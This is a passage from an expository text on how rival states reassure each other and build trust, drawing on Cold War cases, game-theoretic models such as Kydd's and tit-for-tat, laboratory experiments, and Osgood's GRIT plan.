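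The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement because they feared that an accidental collision might start a battle neither government had ordered. For years, their warships had cut across each other's bows and aimed guns at each other, and their aircraft had flown low over the other side's ships. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. In the agreement, the two countries promised to keep their ships clear of each other, not to simulate attacks, and to give warning of exercises that endangered shipping. Their naval officers would meet every year to review complaints.

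The United States and the Soviet Union signed the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in the same week as the Basic Principles, but it lasted much better. Dangerous encounters became less common, and the navies continued their reviews after relations worsened over Afghanistan. In 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, but that was part of a dispute over passage through Soviet territorial waters, which the agreement did not resolve.

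A captain could tell whether another ship had aimed its guns at his, whereas diplomats could argue indefinitely about what counted as "unilateral advantage". The navies also had little to gain from a collision, so obeying the rules did not require either country to give up an ambition. These conditions help explain why the agreement survived, but they also limit what it shows about reassurance, because rules that prevent accidents may do nothing to restrain a government that wants a confrontation.

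### The assurance inside a threat

A government can use any of these methods without threatening its rival. This distinguishes them from the promise of safety that Schelling said every threat contains, which Knopf treats as part of deterrence. Knopf also separates reassurance from promises to defend an ally and from the pledges that nuclear powers give to countries without nuclear weapons. These pledges can be "negative" (not to attack the country) or "positive" (to help it if someone else attacks it).

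Pauly describes the difference as between "I mean you no harm" and "if you comply, I will not harm you". A government making a threat does mean harm under some conditions, and it has to convince the target of both the threat and its limits. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that scholars have neglected these limits because most attribute successful coercion to credible threats alone.

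The settlement of the Cuban missile crisis depended on both threats and reassurance. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, demanded the missiles' removal and prepared to attack the island. On 27 October he wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that if the missiles left under inspection, the United States would end the blockade and give assurances that it would not invade Cuba. That evening his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that time was short, and added privately that American Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey within a few months as long as the Soviet Union kept this secret. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

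The American promise not to invade Cuba was an assurance of the kind Schelling described. The United States had sponsored an invasion the year before, and Khrushchev said he had sent the missiles to prevent another. Historians disagree about how far this was his real motive. But Cuba would be easier to attack once the missiles left, and a threat alone gave Khrushchev no reason to think that Cuba would be safe if he complied. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (2017) finds that assurances are necessary only when war would result without them, and identifies shifting power as one such condition.

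Pauly distinguishes an assurance from an inducement, which is a reward for complying. The rest of the bargain, removing the Jupiters, was an inducement because it gave the Soviet Union something it had not had. The private offer's importance is uncertain, because Khrushchev may already have decided to accept Kennedy's terms when he heard of it. But because the offer stayed secret for years, many people thought that firmness alone had ended the crisis.

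Kennedy's assurance that the United States would not invade Cuba was weaker than it first appeared. Fidel Castro refused to allow inspectors into the country, so Kennedy never made the promise unconditional, as Khrushchev wanted. American-backed sabotage on the island continued in 1963. Still, the United States did not invade, and the American and Soviet governments confirmed their understanding in 1970.

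Such promises are harder to believe when they come from a powerful state, which, as Pauly explains, can carry out its threats more easily but can also hurt the target after it complies. The means of coercion also matters, because a government that has threatened force can often keep its promise by doing nothing, whereas one that has imposed sanctions must act to lift them. Even a promise that brings agreement may not last. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and in 2011 Western governments intervened in the uprising that overthrew its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea cites this as a reason to keep its own weapons. Iran made a nuclear deal in 2015 despite the Libyan example, but Pauly thinks it became unwilling to make another after the United States abandoned the 2015 deal and reimposed sanctions.

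A government can also use false assurances to get what it wants. In September 1938 Hitler said that the Sudetenland was his last territorial demand in Europe. In 1994, as Ukraine was giving up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. In both cases, the country that relied on the promise had given up something that might have helped it resist if the promise was broken.

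### Which form suits which mistrust

The cases suggest that a government should first find out what its rival is worried about. If the rival fears surprise or accident, monitoring and precise rules can help, even when the rival is greedy, because they do not depend on goodwill. Restraint can calm a rival that fears an imminent attack, but it is safest when the government can quickly see whether the rival is also holding back. If the rival doubts the government's ultimate aims, monitoring will not remove the doubt, and the government may need to take a political step that involves sacrifice. A rival under threat mainly needs to know that the demands will stop if it complies. General assurances of peaceful intent will not convince it and might weaken the threat.

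None of these methods gives a rival something that it wants for its own sake. Sadat wanted the Sinai in 1973, and he still wanted it when he went to Jerusalem. The visit helped bring peace because it made Israel readier to give the land back. If Israel had accepted Sadat's recognition and kept the Sinai, he would still have had the grievance that had led him to war.

Egypt and Israel also used several methods in sequence. The disengagement agreements reduced the danger of surprise attack before either side had much reason to trust the other. Sadat's visit then made a larger bargain possible, and the peace treaty kept limits on forces in the Sinai, with international observers to check them. The limits and observers mattered because Sadat could not bind his successor. Israel still held the eastern Sinai when he was killed in October 1981. It handed the area over on schedule the following April,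 knowing that the observers would remain if Egypt's new president turned out to have different aims.

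## Can a state tell what its rival wants?

People can agree about everything a rival has done and still disagree about what it wants. Ziegler (2020) described two common explanations for the poor relations between Russia and the United States. One was that Russia, historically aggressive and imperialistic, had returned to confrontation under Vladimir Putin. The other was that the United States had used its power without restraint after the Cold War and ignored Russia's interests. Ziegler thought much of the relationship was a security dilemma between two arguably defensive powers. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made that view harder to defend but did not settle the disagreement.

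Much of the dispute between the spiral and deterrence models is about what a rival wants, which offensive realists think a government can almost never judge with confidence.

### Why the same conduct fits both types

Security-seeking states arm out of fear, but greedy states arm too, so a build-up is weak evidence of either motive. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is security-seeking, and that 90 per cent of security-seeking states and 95 per cent of greedy ones would arm in the rival's position. If the rival arms, the government should lower its estimate only to 49 per cent. If the rival holds back, the government should raise its estimate to 67 per cent, because security-seeking states are twice as likely as greedy ones to hold back (10 per cent against 5).

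Restraint is less informative when the rival is growing stronger, because a patient greedy state will also behave well while it is weak. If 80 per cent of security-seeking states and 60 per cent of greedy ones would cooperate while rising, then seeing a rising rival cooperate should raise a state's confidence that the rival is security-seeking from 50 per cent to only 57.

*Hedging for Better Bets* models this problem and finds that a declining state can learn more about what a rising state wants by partly containing it, short of war. A greedy state pretends to be friendly so that its rival will relax. It gains less by pretending if the rival stays partly on guard whatever happens. In the model, the declining state then learns enough from the cooperation that remains to decide against preventive war, even when power is shifting a great deal.

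In the example, if containment reduced the share of greedy states that cooperate from 60 to 20 per cent, cooperation would raise trust to 80 per cent. But containment may also frighten security-seeking states. If only 25 per cent of them cooperated, trust after cooperation would be 56 per cent, and the declining state would learn no more than before.

### What the usual indicators can separate

Governments usually look first at a rival's forces. These are most revealing when a state buys weapons it would need only for an attack, even though defensive ones would protect it just as well, but few purchases are so clear. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021) quotes a May 1979 memorandum in which Zbigniew Brzezinski, the American national security adviser, told President Jimmy Carter that even benign Soviet intentions were becoming suspect because of what Soviet forces could now do. The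 United States was also developing new submarine-launched and land-based missiles, so a Soviet adviser could have written the same about the Americans.

A better indicator is whether a state has passed up a gain it could have made easily. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union. A Soviet official could reasonably have inferred that it had no strong wish to conquer his country, but not that it would accept Soviet control of Poland. The inference also depends on how easy the gain would have been. Conquering the Soviet Union would have been very difficult even with a nuclear monopoly, so a greedy United States might have held back too.

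A powerful state that treats weaker neighbours with restraint has probably chosen to, since they can do little to punish it. Harsh treatment is harder to interpret. When Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, American officials concluded, correctly, that the Soviet Union intended to keep control of Eastern Europe. But it might have wanted that control either as a buffer against another invasion or because it valued ruling the region.

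American officials disagreed in much the same way about the Horn of Africa in 1978. Soviet advisers and Cuban troops had gone to help Ethiopia's Marxist government against Somalia, which had invaded the Ogaden region. Brzezinski thought the Soviet Union had "a larger design in mind". Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, wanted to keep the matter separate from the arms talks. The Soviet Union was helping Ethiopia defend itself, and it was also gaining a foothold near the shipping route to the Suez Canal.

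A government's ideology is better evidence of the world it wants than of the risks it would take to bring that world about. Khrushchev (1959), in *Copy of a Note from N. S. Khrushchev to the CPSU CC*, told the Communist Party's ruling Presidium that economic competition, not war, would settle the dispute with capitalism. He still wanted communism to win, and he hoped that large armies would drain Western economies. The note would have confirmed to a Western official that Soviet aims conflicted with Western ones, but it would also have provided some evidence that Khrushchev did not intend to pursue them by invasion. It is more persuasive than a speech would be because he wrote it for colleagues. Public statements of belief can also be informative if a leader's supporters would punish him for abandoning those beliefs.

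A state's conduct at home seems the least direct indicator of what it wants from its rivals. How a government treats journalists or minorities does not change what its army can do. Some repressive governments have shown little interest in conquest, while the United States, a democracy for its white male citizens, took a large part of Mexico in the 1840s. A newer theory nevertheless gives domestic policy an important role because of how signals work.

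### Which costs are informative

A government can't prove that it is trustworthy just by making a sacrifice. In the payoffs used above, winning a rival's cooperation gives either type of state 2, compared with 0 for mutual defection. A security-seeking state gets its 2 by cooperating in return, and a greedy one gets it by exploiting the rival. So if a gesture lowers both types' payoffs by the same amount, a greedy state will be just as willing to make it.

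For a gesture to reassure a rival, making it has to hurt a greedy state more than a peaceful one. Suppose a river divides two countries and one of them destroys its military bridging equipment. It loses little more than the price of the equipment unless it was planning an invasion, which it must now give up as well.

Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, objects that such gestures are often too dangerous to make, because the forces a state would use to attack may also be the ones it needs for defence. Montgomery argues that reassurance is no easier where defence has the advantage. A state can cut its forces more safely in that case, but greedy states will also rely on defensive weapons, so a peaceful state has to make large concessions before anyone can tell it apart from them. On this account, a state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only when offensive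 and defensive weapons are distinguishable and neither offence nor defence has the advantage.

This difficulty remains even though Kydd proved that a suitable first step always exists. A real government has to choose among the forces it has, and its rival has to notice what it has done.

### Khrushchev's troop cuts

Montgomery's cases include Nikita Khrushchev's cuts to the Soviet army. The Soviet Union announced a reduction of 640,000 men in August 1955 and another of 1.2 million in May 1956, without waiting for the West to do the same. Western governments regarded this army as the main threat to Europe. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, put its strength at 175 combat-ready divisions, with another 125 available within 30 days. American officials had doubted that the Soviet Union would give up any of this advantage, so one might expect the cuts to have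 impressed them.

Bowen concludes from Soviet and American records that the 1956 cut was a sincere attempt to reassure and that the Eisenhower administration misread it. Khrushchev wanted to reduce tension and spend more on the civilian economy, and he thought nuclear weapons had made a huge army unnecessary. But he also had a competitive motive. In March 1956 he told the Danish prime minister that Soviet cuts would make it hard for Western governments to justify NATO to their own people.

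American officials did not know how large the Soviet army was. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, complained that the Soviet Union had never given detailed figures. Later evidence showed that the army had been shrinking since Stalin's death in 1953, from about 5.4 million men to 4.4 million by January 1956. The Soviet government got little credit for the reduction because it kept it secret.

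When the Soviet Union cut its forces, President Eisenhower thought it was merely imitating his "New Look", a policy of relying on nuclear weapons and reducing the army. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, thought the country needed more workers in its factories and on its farms, and pointed out that it could quickly call up the trained men again. American intelligence expected the smaller force to be more effective, because the Soviet Union was adapting it for nuclear war.

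These officials were wrong about Khrushchev's sincerity, if Bowen is right, but their doubts were reasonable. Even a greedy Soviet Union would have wanted a smaller army if it had nuclear weapons and too few workers. Leaving Eastern Europe or accepting Eisenhower's 1955 "Open Skies" proposal for aerial inspection might have been more convincing, but Soviet leaders had reason to think both were dangerous. Withdrawal could have removed their buffer, and aerial photographs could have shown a stronger nuclear power where to aim. The case therefore supports Montgomery's objection, since Soviet leaders would have had to take serious risks to offer more convincing evidence than the troop cuts.

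In January 1958 the Soviet Union announced a cut of 300,000 troops, bringing the total cut since 1955 to nearly 2 million, according to *This Day In History*. In a note of December 1959, Khrushchev proposed cutting another 1 to 1.5 million, even if other countries did not follow. He assured his colleagues that this would "in no degree damage our defense", because Soviet missiles could destroy any attacker. He also suggested forming part-time divisions that aircraft could carry to Germany within days. If he was right that the cut was safe, a greedy government could have made it just as easily, so it was poor evidence of peaceful aims.

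The same note does suggest that he understood how the Soviet army looked from abroad. He wrote that keeping the world's largest army alongside such powerful weapons frightened even honest people in the West who wanted to disarm. He added that they might suspect Soviet disarmament proposals were a tactic, since they saw no reduction inside the country. According to the spiral model, governments usually lack this kind of insight.

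When Khrushchev announced a large cut in January 1960, American officials recognised it as a real attempt at reassurance. Bowen thinks they did so partly because the cut was large and partly because they believed Khrushchev was defying his own generals. More generally, Bowen argues that officials believe a signal when the leader sending it risks his own political position. During the 1979 negotiations on long-range nuclear weapons, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev cut off his foreign minister to accept a limit Carter wanted on the production of a bomber. Bowen thinks Brezhnev's willingness to take such risks helped persuade the Carter administration that he was serious.

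A leader's sincere signal does not prove that his state is security-seeking, because a greedy leader might also defy his generals to save money. Khrushchev suspended the cuts in July 1961, saying that the Western build-up over Berlin had compelled him to, as Real Time 1960s' *Tough Talk from Khrushchev* recounts. The suspension also fits either a security-seeking or a greedy state, because the Soviet Union was pressing its own demands over Berlin. A leader who defies his generals also may not last, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power in 1964.

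### A laboratory test of Kydd's model

Historians often cannot establish what a state wanted, but experimenters can assign motives to their participants. Yoder and Haynes did this with 321 people, almost all undergraduates, at Purdue University. Over 18 sessions, they collected 8,046 observations of participants playing Kydd's two-round game.

The computer paired players at random and made each one security-seeking or greedy. Players knew their own type, but only the probability that their partner was security-seeking, which was one third, one half or two thirds. In the second round, a security-seeking player earned $1 for mutual cooperation, $0.67 for exploiting the other, $0.33 for mutual defection and nothing for being exploited. A greedy player earned $1 for exploiting the other and $0.67 for mutual cooperation, with the other payoffs unchanged. First-round payoffs were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6,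 0.8, 1 or 2 times the second-round payoffs. Between rounds, players saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type for a possible 50 cents, and said how confident they were.

The results were in the direction Kydd's mechanism predicts. When the first-round stakes were lowest, security-seeking players sent fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative signals. Since about half of all players were security-seeking, a cooperative move at those stakes was only weak evidence that a player was one of them. At the highest stakes, security-seeking players sent nearly 85 per cent of the cooperative signals, but fewer of them risked cooperating. Pairs of security-seeking players were therefore most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes had been intermediate.

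But players cooperated much less than Kydd's model predicts. With all levels of trust combined, the highest cooperation rate was just over 40 per cent. Even when players had a two-thirds chance of meeting a security-seeking partner, the rate peaked at 54 per cent. When the chance was one third, pairs of security-seeking players failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at middling stakes. The model predicts that every such pair would cooperate at two of those stakes.

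Many players were more suspicious than the evidence justified. When cooperating in the first round had the higher expected payoff for security-seeking players, 43 per cent of them defected. With high trust and first-round stakes of 0.6, they could expect to earn $0.91 by cooperating first and $0.65 by defecting. These defectors also learned less from their partners' actions. After a partner cooperated, their trust rose by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with 25 among those who had cooperated. They guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the cooperators.

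Yoder and Haynes conclude that some people are disposed to assume the worst and others are not, and that anarchy does not force everyone to do so. Who holds office may then matter a great deal. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that officials may reason better than students, though Kertzer's comparisons of political elites with the public give some grounds for doubt. In other ways the laboratory was easier than diplomacy, because the players knew the exact odds that a stranger was greedy, saw every move correctly and had only a dollar or two at stake in each game.

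### Domestic policy as a signal

Leaders may be more willing to send informative signals when doing so is less risky. Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR* summarises a recent theory from Roseanne McManus, a political scientist there, and her coauthors. They argue that domestic policy is often more useful than foreign policy for building trust between rivals, because it can reveal a state's aims without opening it to exploitation. Earlier, Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2023) argued in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that leaders' choices at home can shape their reputations abroad, perhaps as much as their foreign policy does.

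The newer theory depends on what McManus and her coauthors call independence, the extent to which a state's payoff depends only on its own choice. A state that cuts its army may suffer badly if its rival does not, whereas the effects of a land reform are much the same whatever the rival does. In the stag hunt, a security-seeking state that is certain its rival will defect gets −1 from cooperating and 0 from defecting. Suppose instead that 60 per cent of its payoff depends only on its own choice, with values of 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. It now gets 0.8 from cooperating and 0.6 from defecting, so it cooperates even though it expects the rival to defect. A greedy state, for which those two values are reversed, would get 0.2 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting. Because the two types behave differently, the rival can learn something about a state's type from its choice.

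McManus and her coauthors also find that without such independence, trust-building cannot begin below some minimum level of trust, whereas Kydd found no minimum. The difference seems to arise because the newer model starts with two rounds of equal importance, while Kydd lets the first be as small as necessary. With the payoffs used here and equal stakes, a security-seeking state will not cooperate first if its trust is below 25 per cent. In Kydd's model, it would start with a smaller step. McManus and her coauthors reply that a rival may not notice a small step, such as dismantling a few missiles, or may not know how to interpret it. A sufficiently independent domestic reform can be large enough for the rival to notice without endangering the state that makes it.

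The South Korean case begins in May 1961, when army officers led by Park Chung-hee overthrew an elected government. Park had once had Communist ties, and an American intelligence estimate said he might even be a long-term Communist agent. The United States withheld recognition and waited. Park cracked down on Communists and began an authoritarian programme of economic reform. By October the American ambassador was reporting that the new regime "offers much hope", and in November Park visited the White House. South Korea later sent troops to fight alongside the Americans in Vietnam.

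The case shows that repression can reassure a democracy. It is less useful for telling a security-seeking state from a greedy one, because McManus and her coauthors count a government as security-seeking here if it shared American anti-Communism. Park's crackdown was good evidence of which side he was on, but a greedy anti-Communist might have done the same. He also needed American aid, so he may have chosen some policies to please Washington. Gorbachev's reforms, their other main case, are a better test because the Soviet Union was a rival of the United States.

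The theory also requires a state's domestic preferences to correlate with its foreign policy preferences. A moderate correlation is enough in the model, but other governments have to know which domestic policies reflect it, and they may disagree. If Turkey gives Islam a larger role in public life, European analysts may trust it less, while analysts in Islamist states may trust it more. Economic reform is also hard to interpret, because a patient greedy state would want a stronger economy too.

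### Evidence that should change a diagnosis

An observer can usually explain away a single event. American officials in the 1950s treated the size of the Soviet army as a sign of aggression, and when the Soviet Union cut its army, Dulles saw a sign of weakness. On that reasoning, no change in the army's size could have improved their opinion of the Soviet Union. A government can guard against this by deciding beforehand what it would expect each type of rival to do, and how surprised it would be if the rival did something else.

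Several weak signals can add up, but only if they have separate causes. Suppose a state sees a 20 per cent chance that its rival is security-seeking rather than greedy, and the rival then cuts its army, signs a treaty and softens its propaganda. If a security-seeking state would be twice as likely as a greedy one to do each of these, and they are independent, the estimate should rise to 67 per cent. If all three happened because the rival had run out of money, they amount to one piece of evidence, and the estimate should rise only to 33 per cent. The state will learn more if the rival keeps its army small after its economy recovers.

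Evidence of greed needs the same care. A rival that says it is afraid might reject an arrangement that would make it safer but not give it the territory it has demanded. That should lower trust in the rival, unless it had good reason to think the other side would break the arrangement.

Hitler's demands before 1939 concerned German territory or places where most people spoke German. Either a nationalist with limited aims or a conqueror might have made them. The idea that his aims were limited became implausible only when he occupied Prague, since few people in the rest of the Czech lands were German. By then Britain and France could not take back what they had conceded at Munich.

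## Do rivals return restraint?

A government that cannot tell what its rival wants may still influence what the rival does, provided the two expect to keep dealing with each other. A greedy state defects in a single prisoner's dilemma whatever it expects the other side to do, but if the game is repeated, the other side may respond to a defection by refusing to cooperate later.

Suppose two greedy states, A and B, each get 1 per round for mutual cooperation, 2 for exploiting the other and 0 for mutual defection. If there is an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one, the game lasts five rounds on average, and each state can expect a total of 5 if both always cooperate. If A defects in the first round and B never cooperates again, A gets a total of only 2, so A does better by cooperating. But if the chance of another round is only 30 per cent, lasting cooperation is worth about 1.4,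 and A does better by defecting. At 50 per cent, the two choices are equally good.

A long future makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each state expects the other to defect in every round, defecting is still the best reply. Cooperation can also break down when both states know which round is last. Neither can punish a defection in that round, so both plan to defect in it. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

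### Tit-for-tat and its weakness

In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod describes two tournaments he ran to test strategies for the repeated game. He invited experts to submit computer programs and played them against one another. A program earned 5 points for exploiting its opponent, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat, the simplest of the 14 entries, won the first tournament. Axelrod published the results and invited new entries. Tit-for-tat won again against 61 others, even though the entrants knew it had won the first tournament.

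Tit-for-tat can never score more than its opponent in a single match, because it never defects first. It won Axelrod's tournaments because it earned 3 points a round with many other programs and lost very little to the aggressive ones. Its success also depended on which other programs entered. Axelrod found that a more patient program, which retaliated only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. Someone entered it in the second, and it finished 24th because some of the new programs exploited its patience.

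The programs in these tournaments always received accurate information about each other's moves. Governments sometimes misread a rival's moves, and a single error can keep two tit-for-tat players retaliating against each other. In this example, A defects by accident in round 2.

| Round | A | B | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Defects by accident | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
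| 3 | Cooperates | Defects in reply | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Defects in reply | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects in reply | 0 | 5 |

The players go on punishing each other in turn, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Another error may restore cooperation, or it may lead both to defect at once, after which they keep defecting and get 1 point each. If errors keep happening, however rarely, two tit-for-tat players in a very long game spend equal time in all four possible outcomes and average 2.25 points, the same as if they had chosen each move by tossing a coin.

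If A knows that it made a mistake, it can accept B's retaliation without answering it. This remedy fails in the case Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe, where A cooperated but B misread the move.

### How much to forgive

A player using generous tit-for-tat overlooks some defections at random. Per Molander worked out in 1985 how generous a player can be without inviting exploitation. The evolutionary game theorists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund later found that generous strategies took over in computer simulations of evolution in which players occasionally made errors.

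Suppose B cooperates after a defection with probability *g*, and the game is long enough that a delay of one round hardly matters. If A defects once and then cooperates again, it gains 5 − 3 = 2 points in the round when it defects. B retaliates in the next round with probability 1 − *g*, in which case A gets 0 instead of 3, so A's expected loss is 3(1 − *g*). A has no net gain from defecting if 3(1 − *g*) is at least 2, or equivalently if *g* is at most one third.

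If A instead defected in every round, it would get 5 whenever B forgave it and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4*g*. This is more than the 3 it could get from cooperating only if *g* is above one half. The limit of one third is stricter, so B has to stay within it.

When both players forgive one defection in three, an accident leads to two acts of retaliation on average before peace returns, with a 13 per cent chance of five or more. But the limit on how much a player can safely forgive depends on the payoffs. If exploiting the other side were worth 5.5 points instead of 5, the limit would fall from one third to one sixth. A government that slightly underestimates how much its rival would gain by cheating could therefore forgive twice as often as is safe.

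### People playing repeated games

The economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette reviewed laboratory experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2018). People cooperated more when another round was more likely, as the theory predicts. But many failed to cooperate even when another round was likely enough to sustain cooperation in theory. Cooperation became common mainly when it was worth trying with a partner who was as likely to defect in every round as to reciprocate. With the payoffs in the opening example, meeting that condition requires about a 67 per cent chance of another round, compared with the theoretical minimum of 50 per cent. These players needed a margin of safety, as did the participants in Yoder and Haynes's two-round game.

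In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber added errors to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A computer sometimes reversed the move a player had chosen, up to one time in eight, and the partner saw only the result. When cooperation was valuable enough, the successful players were more patient than tit-for-tat. Many waited for two or three defections before retaliating, and they were willing to cooperate again afterwards.

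In these experiments, players choose to cooperate or defect but cannot take what the other has earned. Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues (2013), in *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict*, studied a game closer to war. Two players each divide their points between income and fighting. If neither spends anything on fighting, both keep all their points. Otherwise, a lottery weighted by their spending picks a winner, who decides how much of the loser's income to take. Selfish players who met once would spend half their points on fighting. If each began with 100, each would end with 50 on average, compared with 100 if neither had fought.

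In an experiment, Lacomba and colleagues found that players fought considerably less when they kept the same partner, because some pairs stopped fighting altogether, often after a good deal of conflict. To reach peace, players first had to leave themselves open to attack and decline to take a defeated partner's income. This result is encouraging for advocates of reassurance, but a state that leaves itself open and loses a war may not get another chance, whereas losers in the experiment started the next round with as many points as the winners.

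### Osgood's plan

Tit-for-tat works best from a peaceful start. If two tit-for-tat players are already defecting, neither will ever stop, so the strategy offers no way out of an arms race. Charles Osgood proposed a way out in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, and set out rules for governments to follow.

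| What the government does | Why |
|---|---|
| Announces at the outset that it plans a series of steps to reduce tension | The rival is less likely to take one step for a trick or a sign of weakness |
| Announces each step in advance and carries it out on schedule | The rival can see that its word is good |
| Invites a response in kind but does not make the step depend on one | The rival can respond without appearing to give in to a demand |
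| Chooses steps that the rival can check | Suspicion has less to feed on |
| Continues for some time without a response | A distrustful rival needs time to change its mind |
| Keeps enough force to retaliate | The steps carry some risk but do not endanger the country |
| Answers aggression with a limited response, then resumes | The rival learns that it cannot exploit the policy |
| Varies the subject and place of the steps | No single position becomes dangerously weak |
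| Takes larger steps if the rival responds | Cooperation can grow as trust does |

Osgood's rules are sensible, but two of them are hard to combine. Steps that leave the country secure are weak evidence of its motives, as Khrushchev's troop cuts were. The rival learns more if the government keeps taking steps even when the rival takes none in return. But according to the deterrence model, unreturned concessions would encourage a greedy rival to hold out for more.

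Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, tested parts of the plan in the 1970s and 1980s. Students played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a partner whose moves and messages the experimenters controlled. They generally cooperated more with a partner who announced conciliatory moves and then made them than with one who followed tit-for-tat or mixed its moves without explanation. GRIT also worked with people who had earlier played competitively. *Reciprocating Influence Strategies* (1993), by the political scientist Russell Leng, described GRIT and tit-for-tat as competing to be the most effective strategy overall. However, Lindskold's simulated partner always made the moves it announced, and the students had no generals or allies warning them not to believe it.

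### The Kennedy experiment

The best-known attempt to find GRIT at work between governments concerns the summer of 1963. In a speech on 10 June, President Kennedy called on Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and within days Khrushchev welcomed it and said his country would stop making strategic bombers. The Soviet Union stopped objecting to sending United Nations observers to Yemen, and the United States stopped objecting to the status of Hungary's UN delegation. The two governments agreed on a hotline on 20 June and signed a treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests on 5 August. In October Kennedy approved wheat sales to the Soviet Union.

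The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this sequence *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) and argued that it supported the idea behind GRIT, because one side's symbolic gestures had drawn responses that made larger agreements possible. Progress slowed in the autumn, which Etzioni attributed largely to American reluctance to go further.

Kennedy's 1963 overture to the Soviet Union was a poor experiment because much else had changed. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier. The Soviet quarrel with China was coming into the open, and talks between the two Communist parties broke down in July while the test ban negotiators were at work in Moscow. Khrushchev had agreed to receive those negotiators before Kennedy spoke, so the speech cannot have caused the test ban talks. The two sides also gave up little in their opening gestures. The United States had just completed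 a large series of atmospheric tests, and missiles were making Soviet bombers less important.

A supporter of deterrence could say that American firmness over Cuba had taught Khrushchev caution, and that the speech merely let him show it. The speech may still have helped two frightened governments reach an agreement. Both sides kept building more missiles, so the gestures had at most a limited effect. Some writers see Mikhail Gorbachev's unilateral steps in the 1980s as a stronger case for GRIT, though the end of the Cold War had several possible causes.

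### Reciprocity in the daily news

To reduce the uncertainty of judging from a single episode, researchers can follow the relations between two governments over decades. They use "event data", which they create by taking thousands of news reports of one government's acts towards another and scoring each act for how hostile or cooperative it was. On a scale that the political scientist Joshua Goldstein published in 1992, a military attack scores −10 and giving military aid scores 8.3.

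Goldstein and John Freeman used data of this kind in *Three-Way Street* (1990) to study the United States, the Soviet Union and China during the Cold War. They asked whether one government's recent conduct helped to predict another's, after accounting for the other's own past behaviour. They found a good deal of reciprocity, but also inertia, meaning that each government tended to keep behaving as it had before. A single friendly gesture therefore tended to get a small response that soon faded, so Goldstein and Freeman favoured sustained initiatives.

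In 1997, Goldstein and Jon Pevehouse applied the method to the war in Bosnia. They again found reciprocity between pairs of opponents. They also found that Serb forces tended to treat the Bosnian government better after outside powers had taken a harder line against the Serbs. The war therefore offered evidence that hostility between opponents breeds more hostility, and that pressure from outside powers can improve behaviour.

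Event data show the direction and timing of a response better than its cause. Two governments that meet at a summit both score as cooperative that month, though neither is responding to the other. Newspapers also miss much of what rivals do. They seldom report a decision not to build a missile, which is the kind of restraint advocates of reassurance most want to see returned.

### Bullying, appeasing and reciprocating in a crisis

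Restraint is riskiest when war may be close. Leng and Wheeler (1979), in *Influence Strategies, Success, and War*, compared how states behaved in 20 serious disputes of the twentieth century. They found that reciprocating was the most effective way for a state to avoid both war and diplomatic defeat. Its advantage was greatest against a bullying opponent. They thought that reciprocating let both sides save face and drew on a norm of returning like for like that states everywhere recognise.

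Leng's later data collection, *Behavioral Correlates of War, 1816-1979*, covers more crises, 45 in all, and records how states tried to influence one another and what responses they got. A chapter on method, *Identifying influence strategies by time series* (Leng 1993), gives rules for telling the strategies apart.

| Strategy | Pattern of conduct |
|---|---|
| Bullying | Escalates steadily, leads the other side in doing so and hardly ever makes a conciliatory move |
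| Reciprocating | Matches the other side's rises and falls at about the same level, and escalates after it |
| Appeasing | De-escalates more and more, even if the other side holds steady or escalates |
| Trial-and-error | Switches between escalating and de-escalating, with little relation to what the other side does |
| Stonewalling | Does very little for long periods and makes only hostile moves, after the other side's |

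States that reciprocated were again the most successful at reaching a peaceful outcome they could accept. Leng also found that states had a marked tendency to respond in kind to both threats and conciliatory moves. A government should therefore expect rivals to answer threats with threats more often than Tirpitz expected when he built the German fleet.

The rules classify a state by its conduct over the whole crisis, including its end. Two sides that reach a settlement will usually de-escalate together at the end, which makes both look like reciprocators. In a crisis that escalates out of control, at least one side is likely to look like a bully. Some of the link between reciprocating and success may therefore exist because the way a crisis ends affects how the states are classified.

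### Deterring an attack on an ally

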